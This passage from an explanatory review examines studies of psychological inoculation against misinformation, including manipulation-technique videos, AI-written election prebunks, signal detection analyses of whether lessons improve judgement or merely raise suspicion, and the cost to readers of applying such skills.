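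Each group had fewer than 100 people, so these averages are too noisy to prove much. The significant result was that the petition mainly swayed strong supporters of free markets, and that the inoculation removed this effect. Cook and colleagues measured attitudes only once, right after people read the texts. They also had no group read a list of genuine climate experts, so they couldn't check whether people who had learned to distrust long lists of names would reject that too.

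A later test, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, found a narrower benefit. An inoculation about accuracy slightly improved people's judgement of false statements that argued for delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations), but it did not improve their judgement of the other three kinds of statement tested.

### Ninety seconds of video

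Inoculating people against one argument at a time is slow, so Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos about general manipulation techniques: emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They used deliberately silly examples, from sources such as the cartoon *Family Guy*, to avoid appearing politically biased.

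In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, people watched one of the videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length. Roozenbeek and colleagues report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

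The videos improved recognition of the technique, with effect sizes from 0.28 to 0.68. The effects were smaller on questions closer to what matters outside the laboratory. They ranged from 0.10 to 0.44 for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, and from 0.10 to 0.34 for the quality of decisions about what to share.

These tests have the same gap that Singh and colleagues found in the benchmarks for detectors. The neutral posts didn't use the technique, so a viewer who called every either-or statement a false dichotomy would probably have scored very well. But some either-or statements are fair, such as saying that a council with a shortfall that isn't allowed to borrow must raise money or cut spending. Nobody tested whether the video made people reject statements like that.

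The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, reaching about 5.4 million people. Of these, 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of about five cents each. Within a day, YouTube asked some of the viewers to name the technique in a single headline, such as one that offered only a choice between better education and dealing with street crime. It asked the same questions of similar people who hadn't seen the videos.

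Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better by a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between proportions) of 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. An *h* of 0.09 is at most 4.5 percentage points, or one extra correct answer for every 22 viewers, at a low cost of about $1.10 per extra correct answer. But half of the viewers who answered did so within 18 hours of watching, so the study provides little evidence about the following week. Every test headline also contained a manipulation technique, so the test couldn't show whether people had started to see manipulation everywhere.

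### Prebunks against election rumours

In October 2026, Washington University in St. Louis and Caltech announced a study in which a language model wrote the inoculations. *Royal Society Open Science* published the study, according to *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026). An earlier version, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), describes the full design.

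An August 2024 experiment randomly assigned each of 4,293 registered US voters one of five election rumours, on subjects such as voter fraud and hacked machines. Half first read a "prebunk", a short article rebutting the rumour in advance, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written using facts from the federal agency that handles election security. The others read about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read a lightly shortened article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

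On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about city planning. Among those who had read the prebunk, it went from 4.85 to 4.78. The prebunk therefore barely changed existing beliefs, but it stopped the Breitbart article from strengthening them. The effect of about half a point was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and a smaller effect remained a week later among the 3,520 people who came back.

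Confidence that the national vote count would be accurate also held up better with a prebunk, by about 0.2 points, but the difference was no longer significant after a week. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes this effect as still measurable then, but in the 2024 version of the paper, only the effect on the rumours lasted.

The finding that articles written without human review worked as well as reviewed ones is also uncertain. The team refined its instructions to the model on the voter-fraud rumour and then reused them for the rest, so the comparison is between different rumours as well as different amounts of review. With a fifth of the sample on each rumour, it could also easily have missed a difference.

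Although these articles were described as inoculation, they rebutted specific claims with facts and taught no general skill. The result therefore supports fact-checking as much as it supports teaching people to reason.

A second experiment by the same team comes closer to showing a general effect. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), 5,432 voters took part just before the 2024 election. Most talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article. The prebunks lowered belief in the rumours they addressed by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 after the election. They also lowered belief in rumours they had not addressed, by 0.48 and 0.44 points. For example, people who had read about non-citizens voting became more doubtful about dead people on the voter rolls.

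This could be a skill that transfers, or a habit of dismissing any story about problems with elections. To find out which, the researchers would have to include accurate reports of mistakes on the voter rolls and see whether people still believed them.

The chatbot did no better than the article at reducing belief in the rumours. Only about one person in nine read the article, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot, but the result gives no reason to think that conversation is essential.

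### Better judgement or more suspicion

Readers who become more suspicious can appear to have become more discerning. Suppose a reader believes 93% of true headlines and 69% of false ones before a lesson on manipulation, and 69% and 31% afterward. Discernment, measured as the gap between the two figures, rises from 24 points to 38, but the same change could occur if the reader had learned nothing and only become harder to convince.

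Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each headline gives the reader an impression of how true it seems, that true headlines seem truer on average, and that the reader believes whatever clears some bar. Suspicion raises the bar. Better judgement moves the impressions of true and false headlines further apart, and researchers measure this distance as

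d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69%, about 1.5 for 93% and about −0.5 for 31%.

| Invented reader | True believed | False believed | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1.0 |
| Only more suspicious | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1.0 |
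| Better at telling them apart | 93% | 50% | 43 points | 1.5 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to Bad News, an online game in which players pretend to spread fake news, and found that the game mainly made players more suspicious. *Re-examining the bad news game* summarises their figures. In the largest dataset, with about 14,000 players, the ability to tell true from false improved by 0.17 standard deviations, while the tendency to call things false rose by 0.40. In a smaller controlled experiment, ability rose by 0.09, which was not significant, and suspicion rose by 0.47. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports similar results from a separate experiment.

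Broader reviews offer more support for inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (by 0.36) and real information as more credible (by 0.20), so suspicion alone could not explain the results. Their willingness to share misinformation did not change reliably. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from real information without making them more suspicious overall.

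This review is the more useful of the two because its method distinguishes better judgement from increased suspicion. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote it, helped to develop the interventions, so an independent replication would be useful. The critics may also be right about some games or test headlines, even if the average doesn't show it.

More ordinary lessons do seem to spread doubt. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Almost all of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. The effects were clear in the United States and Poland but not significant in Hong Kong. Gentler versions, such as tips about partisan bias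 instead of fake news, did no better. When the researchers checked again in the United States a week later, both the good and bad effects had vanished.

This side effect matters because most of what people read is true. Suppose 95 of every 100 posts are true and a lesson lowers belief in all posts by five percentage points. The reader then loses 19 true beliefs for every false one avoided.

### From the test to the feed

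Recognising a trick when asked about it in a survey is easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed 3,832 people an unskippable video partway through a simulated feed, either the emotional-language one or an unrelated one.

The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts (by 0.16 standard deviations) only when every post in the feed came from the test material on emotional language. The effect on sharing disappeared when the researchers mixed in posts that used other tricks. It was also absent with real tweets, but that result is harder to interpret because a computer had scored those tweets for emotion, not manipulation, and people have no reason to stop sharing an honest tweet because it is sad.

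Writers can also make faulty reasoning harder to see. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotion to 200 textbook fallacies while trying to keep that reasoning intact. One original fallacy was that ferrets must be good companions because more and more people keep them, and a model added a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room.

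People called 91% of the original arguments fallacious and 86% of the 800 rewritten versions. Their F1 score for naming the fallacy fell by 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48. Slipping a few loaded words into the existing sentences was the most damaging method and the least conspicuous. People did worst on arguments that made them feel afraid or sad.

The rewritten arguments were barely more convincing than the originals, so people may have missed the fallacies without being persuaded. Some of the drop in detection may also come from the rewriting, because in an earlier check the models had preserved the original fallacy only 89% of the time. And since Chen and colleagues included no sound arguments, we can't tell whether emotion made people worse at judging reasoning or only less inclined to call arguments fallacious. Even so, this is a problem for lessons that use tidy examples, because anyone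 with a chatbot can quickly make a bad argument look less like those examples.

### What it costs readers

A video takes a minute and a half, and a debate with a tutor takes several exchanges on a single statement, but using the skill afterwards takes more time and effort. In the overreliance experiments, people who judged claims from source passages took about two and a half minutes per claim. At that rate, questioning 20 posts a day would take 50 minutes. The students who tried critical reading for the Iffy-Or-Not project found it tiring after a handful of comments.

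Few people will voluntarily put in the time and effort that this teaching takes. More than four in five of the people who saw the YouTube advertisements watched for less than 30 seconds. In the second election experiment, about a third of the voters assigned to a group were missing from the final sample because they gave up, or because the polling company screened them out or removed them for careless answers. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* notes that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation, and a tutor that people have to seek out would probably reach even fewer of them.

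Schools are an exception, because pupils have time and a teacher who can notice when a question is misguided. People about to act on a claim, for example by sharing it or voting on it, are another, since they might ask one good question even if they wouldn't ask twenty. For everyone else, someone other than the reader will probably have to question the arguments. The election team hopes that officials will use its tool to draft prebunks as rumours appear, and many of those officials already spend their days answering calls about rumours.
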